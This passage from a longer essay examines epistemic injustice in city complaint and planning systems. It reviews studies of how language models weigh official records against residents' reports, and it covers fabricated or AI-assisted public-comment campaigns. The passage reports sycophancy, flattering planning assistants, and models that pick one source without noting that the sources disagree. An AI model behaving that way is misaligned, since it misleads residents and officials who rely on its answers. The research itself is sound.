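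Forms can exclude what residents know before any model processes it. If a form asks only whether the heat is on or off, a tenant can't report that it comes on for an hour each morning and then stops. The tenant understands the problem, so this isn't Fricker's hermeneutical injustice. It is closer to contributory injustice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026), following Dotson, uses that term for cases where people have their own ways of understanding a situation but the dominant framework doesn't take them up.

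A better form can help. *EJAI* (2026) describes a system for disputes about data centers that sets testimony beside official metrics and states which data are missing. The system acknowledged gaps in 32 of 33 cases. However, two participants said the metrics on the map felt official, so people may still take testimony less seriously than the number beside it. A free-text box is also no improvement unless someone later uses what residents write in it.

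Evidence standards can shut people out even when everyone faces the same rule. In Barry, the applications for the plant ran to many hundreds of pages, and residents had to answer with several hundred of their own. A senior official at the regulator, Natural Resources Wales, explained that its decisions must follow the law and are open to appeal and judicial review, which is a good reason for strict standards. But if residents can challenge a pollution model only with another model, those who can't afford one will lose even when they are right. The regulator could instead take the residents' observation and ask the developer, which already has the model, to rerun it with an inversion.

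### Measuring the credibility gap

Quaresmini and colleagues measure epistemic injustice as the distance between an ideal condition and the actual one. For testimony, the ideal is that a speaker gets as much credibility as their reliability warrants:

credibility gap = | reliability − credibility assigned |

In the drains example, residents of the south district have a reliability of 0.8, but a model that relies on the records gives them a credibility of 0.4, so the gap is 0.4. The gap for the north is zero. The same subtraction measures smothering as the difference between what a person could safely share and what they do share, and quieting as the difference between what a speaker could contribute and how much of it the audience takes up. Quaresmini and colleagues then use indices from economics to measure how unevenly the gaps fall across people and groups. They tried these indices in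 a simulation of an online platform that recommends content, which is quite different from a city's system for handling complaints.

The formula measures the size of the error but not its direction. Someone with a reliability of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.6 has a gap of 0.3, and so does someone with a reliability of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9. Quaresmini and colleagues focus on credibility deficits and leave a full treatment of excess credibility for later work. A city that used the measure should also record whether each person was believed too little or too much.

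A single reliability figure per person can also hide errors. Suppose a resident is right 90 percent of the time about water in the yard but only 30 percent of the time about its cause, and makes both kinds of claim equally often. If a system assigns 60 percent reliability to everything the resident reports, the average gap between assigned and actual reliability is zero, even though the system gives far too little weight to the observations and far too much to the explanations.

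If reliability means the share of reports that turn out to be right, two equally good observers can seem very different because floods are more common where one of them lives. Comparing their likelihood ratios avoids this problem.

This assumes that someone knows how reliable people are. In the example, 80 of the south's reports were accurate, but the city has confirmed only 40. It knows that 10 others were false, and nobody checked the remaining 50, so from what the city knows, the accurate share could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Even careful measurement of a gap doesn't show what caused it. Quaresmini and colleagues call a gap an injustice only if it is systematic and shaped by prejudice about identity.

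### What does a city owe the people who report?

On one view, a resident's credibility should match their reliability. The definition of testimonial injustice seems to require this, since people can receive less credibility than they deserve only if some level is the right one. Under this standard, the weight that is fair to the resident also gives the city its best estimate. *The epistemic dimension of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also counts it as unjust to give people too much credibility because of their age, gender or ethnicity.

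Often a system has no data on how reliable a particular person is, so it uses an average for people like them. Suppose tenants' reports are right 60 percent of the time and homeowners' reports 80 percent. Giving every tenant a credibility of 0.6 would be accurate on average and need not involve prejudice, but it would be unfair to a tenant who had photographed the thermometer reading they reported. The system should first use information about the report itself, including how the person found out. After that, the person's status as a tenant may add very little.

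Injustice can also make people's testimony less reliable. *Privilege Under Review* (Hummel 2026), a paper on AI in health care, discusses the philosopher David Coady's argument that if a group has been unjustly kept ignorant about something, its opinions on that subject are more likely to be wrong, and giving them less weight may be reasonable. Coady separates the claims about which people are unjustly ignorant from the claims about which others unjustly disbelieve them. For example, tenants whose landlord tells them nothing about the boiler may be wrong about why the heat failed but still know how cold the bedroom is.

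A more generous proposal would give extra credit to people whom officials have long disbelieved. It appeals partly because some records are biased. Raising the south district's credibility from 0.4 to 0.8 would correct for the missing inspections, but that only matches credibility to reliability using better data. Extra credit would mean going above 0.8, which could harm other residents. Suppose only 60 of the south's 100 reports had been accurate, and the city had crews for 100 visits. Sending them all to the south to make up for past neglect would find 60 blocked drains, while sending them all to the north would find 80.

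If a city has disbelieved residents of its south district in the past, that is a better reason to check their reports more often than to believe them more readily. The city knows much less about the accuracy of the south's reports than the north's, so it has more to learn from visiting the south. If reports from the two districts are equally accurate, it can send crews to the south first without finding fewer blocked drains.

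A right to be heard and answered doesn't depend on accuracy. Hacking and colleagues argue that, whatever the outcome, planners should ensure that community voices are "not just heard, but seen to be heard". Fricker's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and a mere source of information, such as a damp wall, suggests a reason. The formulas for partly reliable witnesses treat a resident and a sticking gauge alike, which is fine for calculating a probability. But a resident, unlike a gauge, can explain what they saw or object that the city is asking the wrong question.

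Byskov (2020) proposes five conditions for epistemic injustice, including prejudice, a stake in the decision and relevant knowledge. Having a stake in a decision doesn't make someone knowledgeable about it. Airline passengers, for example, have a stake in a safe flight, but most have nothing useful to say about how to fly the plane. This example supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because a passenger who sees smoke coming from a wing does have relevant knowledge, and the airline owes all the passengers an explanation if the plane turns back.

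An answer can be useful even when it rejects a resident's report. A health agency that rejects a suspected cancer cluster can confirm that residents counted the cases correctly and explain how often chance alone would produce that many. An automatic thank-you message gives residents nothing to dispute, so a proper reply names the evidence that outweighed their report and the evidence that would change the decision. But the authorities in Flint could have answered every complaint this way and still left the lead in the water, so a right to an answer can't replace the duty to weigh reports accurately.

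### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel objects that people who warn of epistemic injustice in health AI often presume that prejudice is involved. Hummel argues that they need evidence both that an injustice is present and that it makes the system's effects undesirable on balance.

Discounting what someone says isn't unjust in itself. Staff may ignore a patient because they trust computers too much, which is a problem but has nothing to do with who the patient is. The discount may also be correct. If a tool has proved much better than patients and doctors at predicting something, following it on that question need not be unjust, and siding with the people could give their judgment more weight than it deserves.

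The demand can be met. NarxCare is software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription painkillers. Researchers compared one of its risk measures with a standard screening test and found that patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel accepts that this is an epistemic injustice, because in practice clinicians have to use the scores, which discredit people who know something relevant. But this evidence is about accuracy and doesn't show that anyone was prejudiced. Hummel seems to apply a lower standard here than the general argument requires, and that standard is more useful for judging software.

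The Barry and New York cases both give good reasons to investigate, but their evidence doesn't meet even that lower standard. Nobody in the Barry study checked the residents' claim about the smoke, and New York tenants' difficulty in proving they have no heat doesn't show how often their complaints are accurate.

Under Hummel's other requirement, a real injustice might sometimes be worth accepting, because justice is one consideration among several. During a flood, a city might evacuate a street based on its model and ignore residents it has no time to question. That could be the right decision even if some of them had good information, though the city would still owe them an explanation afterward. Justice conflicts with other considerations less often in slower decisions, because officials who ignore accurate reports usually make a worse decision as well as an unfair one, as in Flint.

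The worry about unearned privilege applies to residents too. Barry's campaigners had the time and skill to write hundreds of pages. A system that gave more credibility to "the community" might mostly benefit groups like theirs, at the expense of neighbors who never come to a meeting. The same worry applies equally to a landlord whom officials believed without checking, and to a model that nobody has validated for the town. Quaresmini and colleagues note that attention is scarce on online platforms, so excess credibility for dominant users can directly cause a deficit for marginalized ones. The same could happen with inspectors' time, which is also scarce.

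Hummel concedes that a demand for evidence can itself be unjust, and gives the example of fibromyalgia, which causes symptoms that established tests don't detect. Insisting on a positive test would rule out patients' evidence in advance. *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, by Muldtofte, Færge and colleagues, responds to a similar critique by other researchers and argues for using a variety of research methods. Interviews can be good evidence of how officials treated people in Barry, but they are weaker evidence of where the smoke goes, which somebody would have to measure.

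It also matters who has to produce the evidence. Unlike a tenant, the city can examine every complaint it has closed. Hummel argues that nobody should withhold credibility on mere supposition either, which supports putting the burden of proof on the city. A system withholds credibility on supposition when it gives the south district a credibility of 0.4 because inspectors never looked at half of its reports.

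The city could start by visiting the sites in a random sample of the reports it closed without a visit. If these reports are as accurate as the ones it did check, the city has been giving southern residents too little credibility. Showing prejudice would take more evidence, such as identical reports being treated differently under different names. If officials respond to the sample by correcting the records and retraining the model, they probably made an honest mistake, but if they find reasons to keep disbelieving southern residents, that looks much more like what Fricker means by prejudice.

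## What do language models do when a person contradicts their sources?

When a resident emails that a culvert has collapsed but last year's inspection report lists it as clear, the weight a language model gives to each depends on tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers have only recently begun to measure these tendencies. Nearly all their experiments use trivia, exam questions or invented facts, so applying the results to a culvert takes some inference.

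### What developers say models should do

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models largely lets Claude judge how much to rely on documents, search results and the output of other software. For example, Claude may rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more skeptical of a low-quality website. The constitution also asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, or giving a user's opinion more weight than the evidence warrants. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when an official scientific or government body disagrees. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to help users without flattering them. How a user phrases a question should not change the facts in the answer, and the model should not change its position solely to agree with the user.

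Under either document, a resident's good evidence could outweigh an official dataset. Which passage applies depends on who is using the agent. If the resident is chatting with the agent, the resident is the user, and the guidance on sycophancy applies. If a planner pastes in the resident's email, the planner is the user, and the email is one more document for the agent to weigh.

### Government agencies, newspapers and neighbors

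In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how much the name on a document matters when two claims differ in no other relevant way. They used 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or organization that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose which detail was right. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer with no sources named, then attached invented sources and measured the change. They tested 7,440 conflicts and showed each pair in both orders because a model might favor an option for its position.

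Eleven of the 13 models favored government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Every model also preferred a claim with a named source, even a social media account, to a claim with none. Models favored sources with a larger circulation or more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models slightly favored a newspaper from the same place as the subject.

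This ranking is often sensible, since an agency can usually check a date better than a stranger can. But the labels showed only who was speaking, not how they knew. A resident who stood beside the culvert this morning would have the same label as one who had never seen it. Schuster and colleagues caution that no ranking is right in every context, and that marginalized people can be more credible than an institution that reproduces inequalities of race or gender.

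The tables didn't show which detail was right, so "Can't be answered" would have been a good answer, but most models rarely chose it when it was offered. With sources named, seven models gave it an average probability below 4 percent, and only one gave it more than 50 percent. A planning agent that behaved this way would side with either the inspector or the resident without telling anyone that they disagreed. However, the models in this test couldn't reason first or write a longer answer, and an agent could usually do both.

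A model's answer about which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict which one it will follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models ranked the sources one way when asked directly and the opposite way when choosing between tables.

Repetition could also overturn the ranking. When one social media user's table appeared twice beside a single table from a government agency, every model favored the repeated claim. The swing averaged 30 points, almost as much as the 34 points when two different users posted identical tables. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy of the table, the models still favored the government's table and the swing was about 6 points. The models were therefore responding mostly to duplicated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

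In a real planning archive, this weakness may favor the official figure more often than the resident's account. An inspection result can reappear in a maintenance plan, a budget paper and a council report, and a search could retrieve all of them along with a single email from the resident. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79 percent.

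Calling a source an "expert" also has a large effect on models' answers. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions after reading that a group of friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The group was wrong half the time. When nine experts backed a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models gave that answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when the nine were other language models. With no advice, the models got 10 to 12 percent of these questions wrong, so wrong answers from other language models raised the error rate by only a few points.

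Friends had about as much influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved toward a human expert at least 81 percent of the time and toward a friend at most 40 percent of the time. The researchers had assigned the answers at random in these experiments, so the label "expert" did not indicate who was right.

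### Reliable and unreliable sources of the same kind

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, which is harder than distinguishing a government agency from a stranger. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a certain year. They then told the model that a named site had given some figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct value. The 132 sites were real and varied in popularity and reliability.

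In nearly 670,000 trials, the name of the site made almost no difference to how much the models changed their answers. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Given the same claim from two sites, the models changed their answer more for the reliable one only 51 or 52 percent of the time. The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had verified what the site said.

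This is compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. In their study, the models compared different types of source side by side and had no knowledge of the invented facts. Here the models saw one source at a time, always a news site, and already had an answer of their own. Together, the two studies suggest that models respond much more to the type of source than to how often that particular source is right.

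Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling good sites from bad. GPT-5 kept 92 percent of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 53 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, when models changed a wrong answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it. This result is less bad than it seems, because four of the five multipliers made the site's figure false.

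The models had some information about the sites' reliability. When a prompt asked them to rate each site first, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. Their changes then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but the correlation with the sites' actual reliability rose only to about 0.09. Asking a model to assess a source before using it takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it can't supply a track record the model hasn't learned, and no model will have learned how often the people on a particular street are right about their drains.

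Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that the models' first answers were much more accurate for countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for others. The models generally handled new claims best on the question sets they had already answered most accurately. If the same pattern holds between places, a planning system would make the worst use of corrections in places where its own answers are least accurate and corrections are most needed.

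### Models that resist users also resist good evidence

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings, which reward agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this puts too much emphasis on the user, because models change their answers in response to all kinds of information in the conversation, of which a user's false belief is one example.

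One study tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. It then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made the claim. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but experts, reference works and groups of agreeing sources influenced them far more than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record on earlier questions. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually chose the source's.

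The user's approval seems to have mattered little. The models followed false claims about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer.

Results from a lookup tool that the model had called itself influenced the models especially strongly. A user who merely reported that the tool had returned an answer influenced most of the models nearly as much. This could matter for planning systems, which get much of their data by querying databases. A system might give an outdated entry in the culvert register too much weight because it arrives as a tool result. Conversely, if a resident writes that the gauge at the bridge reads two meters, the system could treat the message like a reading from the gauge before anyone has checked it.

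The difference between the models is the most important result for planning. Half the claims in this comparison were false, and the other half corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

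Half the suggestions were corrections, so these averages limit how well either model can have done. Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46 percent of the credible source's corrections, even if it accepted none of that source's false claims. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96 percent of the false claims, even if it also accepted every correction. A city would want a model that gives good evidence much more weight than a bare assertion. Opus 5's acceptance rates for the two are only six points apart, so it resists users mostly because it tends not to change its answer, whoever disagrees.

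Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. Prompts that mentioned only the user also made models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. The more such a measure reduced deference to users, the more it tended to reduce acceptance of reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models. A city that told its agent not to give in to complaining residents could therefore make it less willing to accept an engineer's correction.

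Shapira and colleagues looked for a common cause of sycophancy and acceptance of corrections in two smaller open models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they selected 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only examples with external sources, about a third matched the first set. That is well below the 70 to 85 percent that matched when they repeated the first selection with new examples. So it may be possible to train a model to resist unsupported claims while still accepting good corrections, but the researchers describe this as an open goal.

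Whether a user's influence makes an answer worse also depends on how far the model had already moved. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for each probability in Bayes' rule, calculated the answer those probabilities implied and compared it with the answer the model gave. It then added an opinion from either a named third party or the user. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was acceptable in a given culture. Most of the models were small, but they included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

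Every model moved further toward an opinion when it came from the user instead of a third party. This roughly tripled the odds for the smallest Llama model. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion raised the odds by 38 percent, and having it come from the user raised them by only about another 8 percent. The user's opinion usually increased a model's error when the model had updated too much on the other evidence, and usually reduced it, though only by accident, when the model had updated too little.

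Atwell and colleagues applied Bayes' rule only to the other evidence, so they counted any weight given to the user's opinion as a mistake. That standard is fair when a user only has a hunch about how a negotiation will end, but it would be wrong for a resident who has seen the water, because the resident's statement is itself evidence.

### The wording of a report

The wording of a claim can affect whether a language model accepts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analyzed the answers of 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted only facts that a model had answered correctly beforehand. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average. So were formal language, appeals to authority and sentences worded for a small child.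 Claims were less persuasive when the speaker said they might be true, put them as a question or presented them as someone else's belief, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London."

A model can reasonably give less weight to a speaker who says "might", but formal language is poor evidence about the state of a drain. A resident who writes "The culvert might be blocked, could someone look?" uses two of the less persuasive forms, while a consultant's report uses formal language and cites authorities. In a dispute like the one over the wood-burning plant in Barry, a model with these tendencies could favor the developer before considering what either side had observed. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often, so wording may also have a smaller effect on current frontier models, but this study can't show that.

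Newer models do respond to a subtler difference, whether a fact is presented as something they learned or something a person said. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 combinations of model and settings, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5. The models estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading one more fact that made it more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if a water-splashing festival is on nearby. Each new fact was introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

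In all 15 combinations, estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the change was 2 to 9 points smaller with "Someone said that". A discount for hearsay makes sense, but Jhang's data don't establish how large it should be. In some models, the phrase also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often. That is harder to defend, because doubting a report is seldom a reason to conclude the opposite.

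Du and colleagues found no significant effect for hearsay, which they worded as "I've heard that". The two findings can both be right, because they tested whether each wording was unusually persuasive among all 19 wordings. Hearsay could be less persuasive than a plain statement and still rank near the middle.

Planning software could create this difference by accident. Many systems summarize public comments before passing them to a model. If a summary reads "a resident said the culvert has collapsed" but the inspection result is copied as "culvert clear", a firsthand observation looks like hearsay and a year-old observation looks like a fact. Presenting both observations in the same form, each with its observer and date, would avoid that.

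### A forecaster's track record

Models can use a person's track record if they are given it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two people forecast the river's level every week. A 20-week log showed that one had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated from 0 to 100 how likely various claims were, given who endorsed them.

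The models gave new river forecasts 16 to 41 points more when they came from the forecaster with the better record. Taking the two records at face value would give a difference of 40 points, so most of the models used the records but gave them too little weight by that standard.

In five of the six models, the record also affected claims other than forecasts. The better forecaster got an extra 18 to 30 points for natural explanations of events in the village, such as a fever caused by conditions in the goat pens, but almost no extra points for spiritual explanations, such as spirits from the burial ground. In the sixth model, Llama 3.3, the record had little effect except on further forecasts.

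Guan is mainly interested in the line between natural and spiritual claims, but the goat pen result may be more worrying for planning. Someone who is right about river levels doesn't necessarily understand fevers, so a city that gave a model a resident's track record would also need to specify what kind of claim the record covers.

The forecaster's own explanation of the method also changed the results. In some versions the better forecaster described reading a marked post in the water, and in others receiving word from a river spirit, but the log was the same. In the spirit version, all six models gave the forecaster's natural explanations less extra weight, by about 5 to 18 points, and GPT-5 gave them none.

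This is partly reasonable, since someone who credits a spirit has given no sign of understanding natural causes. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 gave the forecaster's record about as little weight when the forecasts came from an intuitive sense of the river. Many experienced people can't explain how they know the water is about to rise. Guan measured the discount on claims about village events, not on river forecasts, so the result doesn't show that models would ignore what such a person says about the river. The test also used only eight pairs of explanations from one invented village.

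### When the instructions decide

How a model treats a contradiction also depends on how it interprets the task. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single unattributed false sentence before a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 98 to 99 percent of cases. Opus 5 was far more resistant to contradiction, but the difference may arise because an unexplained sentence followed by a question resembles a reading test, in which the right answer is whatever the passage says.

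When the models answered first and were then told that a new source disagreed, they changed their answer less often, in about 85 percent of cases. Obscure facts were easier to overturn than famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 85 percent of the time on the least-known subjects and 54 percent on the best-known. A culvert in a small town is more obscure than anything in that test, so a model will probably have learned little in training that it could weigh against a report about the culvert, whether true or false.

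Explicit instructions had a larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

However, models don't fully obey such instructions. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 on questions where it had to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 34 percent when the contradiction was plausible. A false report that fits the setting may therefore influence a planning system's answer even when the designers have told the model to disregard it.

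Sun and colleagues also included tasks in which the correct response was to report both answers and explain the contradiction, which is closer to what a planner needs than choosing one answer. Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge lowered performance on every kind of task that required knowledge, but made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

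These results suggest that a planning agent's answer may not reflect how credible it finds a resident. If its designers told it to answer from city records, it may repeat the inspection report because of that instruction, however convincing the resident's email is. The designers would then have decided how much weight the resident's testimony gets, perhaps without realizing it.

### An agreeable planning assistant

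In one experiment, people did discuss a planning project with language models. For *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online, most of them living in the United Kingdom, to play citizens of a fictional city. The participants learned about a street redesign adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, and talked to two AI characters. Flo answered factual questions using prepared information, and Gustavo encouraged people to reflect on trade-offs and other points of view.

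Fifty-three percent of participants had high trust in the information the characters gave. Eight people, or 4 percent, remarked without being asked that the characters tended to agree, flatter or reassure too much. Most of these comments were about Gustavo. More people may have noticed, because the comments came from open questions about the characters in general. Other participants thought the AI was biased toward the project, like a "salesperson".

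An assistant could easily have both faults, praising a resident's insight in every reply while taking all its facts from the developer or the city. The resident might feel heard even though nothing they said had changed the estimate or reached an official.

The participants asked detailed questions, such as whether the new trees would root properly and who would collect the leaves. They also asked about cost, which neither the official documents nor the project material covered. Hausladen and colleagues had added cost information to the characters' facts after people in trial runs asked about it. But the participants had no experience of the street, so they couldn't contradict the facts with local testimony. The experiment shows that some people notice when an assistant is agreeable, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would have accepted a correct objection.

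### A resident facing an official dataset

None of these experiments set a resident's firsthand report against an official dataset about a real place. The Houston flood test came closer because it used residents' real reports, but it didn't vary who was speaking. What follows is therefore inference. A model that reasons at length before answering could also behave differently.

If a planner gives the agent both the inspection report and the resident's email, most of the measured tendencies favor the report. It comes from a government agency, it uses formal language, and other city documents may repeat it. The email is recent and firsthand, which would matter a lot to a careful reader, but none of these experiments measured how much weight models give these qualities. Without an instruction to look for disagreements, the agent might simply answer that the culvert is clear.

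In a direct chat, the choice of model could matter more than the resident's evidence. A model like Sonnet 5 would probably accept that the culvert has collapsed, then change its answer again if it found the culvert listed as "clear" in the register. A model like Opus 5 might keep whichever answer it gave first. Either model might answer without asking when the inspector last visited.

If the agent has no record of the culvert, it will probably accept what the resident says. This helps when the resident is right, but the agent would have accepted a false claim almost as easily.

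A city can't change these tendencies itself, but it can change what the model reads. If the two accounts are labeled "city record" and "resident comment", the model may choose between them by label. The city can instead describe how each person knows, as in "an inspector looked from the road last March" and "a resident stood beside it this morning".

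## How can a system allow for fabricated, copied or self-interested reports?

A planning system can receive fabricated reports with no real witness, many copies of one report, and reports from real witnesses who will gain something if the system believes them. It should discard fabricated reports and give interested witnesses less weight without ignoring them. Copies add little to the first report, as the example of the flooded street showed, so the system should count the whole group roughly once. One rule can't cover all three problems, because a test for robots wouldn't catch a landlord who exaggerates, and a ban on people with a stake would exclude nearly everyone who lives near the problem.

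### Automated and AI-written comments

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million Californians, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, items on the board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails. They came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

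Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency asked 172 of the named senders whether they had written. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found messages under different names from one CiviClick address, and an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had drafted. The agency drew no definitive conclusion about the whole batch, and five replies were too few to support one. Even if the five were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with a fabrication rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

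It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the emails and whether the emails decided the vote. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though the company sells AI tools for personalizing messages. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and some of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost.

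The evidence is firmer in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI, not the residents themselves, sent at least 85 letters about a similar rule on water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the Council didn't answer questions about what the money was for. The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

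In the summer of 2025, commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, received an estimated 1,000 to 1,500 near-identical emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that when two commissioners replied, constituents told them they hadn't sent anything. The pipeline company, Williams, maintained that residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page. But one of its employees told the board that supporters had opted in on a "holistic basis", and he didn't confirm that each had agreed to the specific message. So some of them may have signed up without making the statement sent under their names. The emails again came through CiviClick, and again nobody has shown that AI wrote them.

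A British service called Objector openly uses AI, but its users are real people. For £45, it produces letters, reports, speeches and a video for people objecting to a planning application, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' article *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes what may be the same service as automatically sending a user's comment to every project under review. If Pinsent Masons is right, Objector is closer to a cheap planning consultant. It could introduce errors that officials then rely on, but it could also help people like the residents of Barry, who had to answer a developer's paperwork with several hundred pages of their own.

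Fabrication occurred on a much larger scale in a British government consultation on vapes in October 2023. According to press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study, quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), the health department identified 76 percent of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 percent supported the plans. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be roughly 20 percent.

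These campaigns mostly manufactured opinions, so they are an imperfect guide to false reports about a place. Fabrication does the most damage where an agency treats the number of messages as evidence, because the agency then needs to know that each person exists. The merit of an argument, such as the complaint that electric water heaters cost too much, doesn't depend on who wrote it, and staff can check the prices. A report of a collapsed culvert needs only one honest witness, and staff can inspect the site.

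### Neighbors with something to gain

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) measured how much a stake in the outcome distorts what people report. The researchers recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in Amravati, India. Neighbors met in groups of about five, and each person privately ranked the group by how much a $100 grant would increase each owner's profits. The researchers then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners, so they could measure the grant's effect at each rank by comparing owners who received one with those who didn't.

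On average, a grant raised a household's monthly income by about 9.5 percent of the grant's value, and its monthly business profits by about 11.4 percent. For owners whose neighbors had ranked them in the top third, the estimates ranged from 24 to 30 percent. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but discovered a coding error in one table. With the error corrected, survey data alone now predict returns better than the neighbors' rankings alone, but the two together generally still predict better than the data alone. Owners in the top third on survey data earned an estimated 25.8 percent a month in extra profits, compared with 37.8 percent for the top third on data and rankings combined.

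To test the effect of a stake, Hussam and colleagues told half the participants that whoever their group ranked highest would get extra tickets in the grant lottery. The tickets depended only on rankings of income, assets and expected profits, which the researchers could compare with survey answers. The correlation between the rankings and those answers was 30 to 34 percent lower than in groups with nothing at stake. People favored themselves, their families and their close friends.

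About two thirds of the correlation remained, so the self-interested reports still contained a lot of information. But the stake was small. The top-ranked person got only one extra ticket per ranking, on top of the 20 everyone had, although participants didn't know this when they answered. A bigger prize might have distorted the answers more.

When people stand to gain from reporting a problem, their reports are weaker evidence, mainly because false reports become more common. Suppose a city starts to compensate people on flooded streets, and the share of dry streets with a false report rises from 4 to 12 percent. If residents still report 80 percent of real floods, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 7. A report then raises the estimated probability of a flood from 5 percent to 26 percent instead of 51, which is still enough to justify sending someone to look. Self-interest can also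 make a report more credible, since a homeowner who is about to sell has little reason to invent a flood.

### Paying for truthful answers

Some groups in Amravati could also earn money for telling the truth. Paying for accuracy is easy when someone can check the answers later, but often nobody can. Hussam and colleagues used Jens Witkowski and David Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that compares each person's answers with other people's.

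In the simplest version, everyone answers a yes-or-no question and predicts what share of the others will say yes. Suppose the question is whether Asha earns the most in the group, and the researchers want to pay Meena for her answer.

1. They take another person's prediction. Ravi, say, expected 40 percent to answer yes.
2. If Meena answered yes, they raise Ravi's prediction by a fixed amount, here to 60 percent. If she answered no, they lower it to 20 percent.
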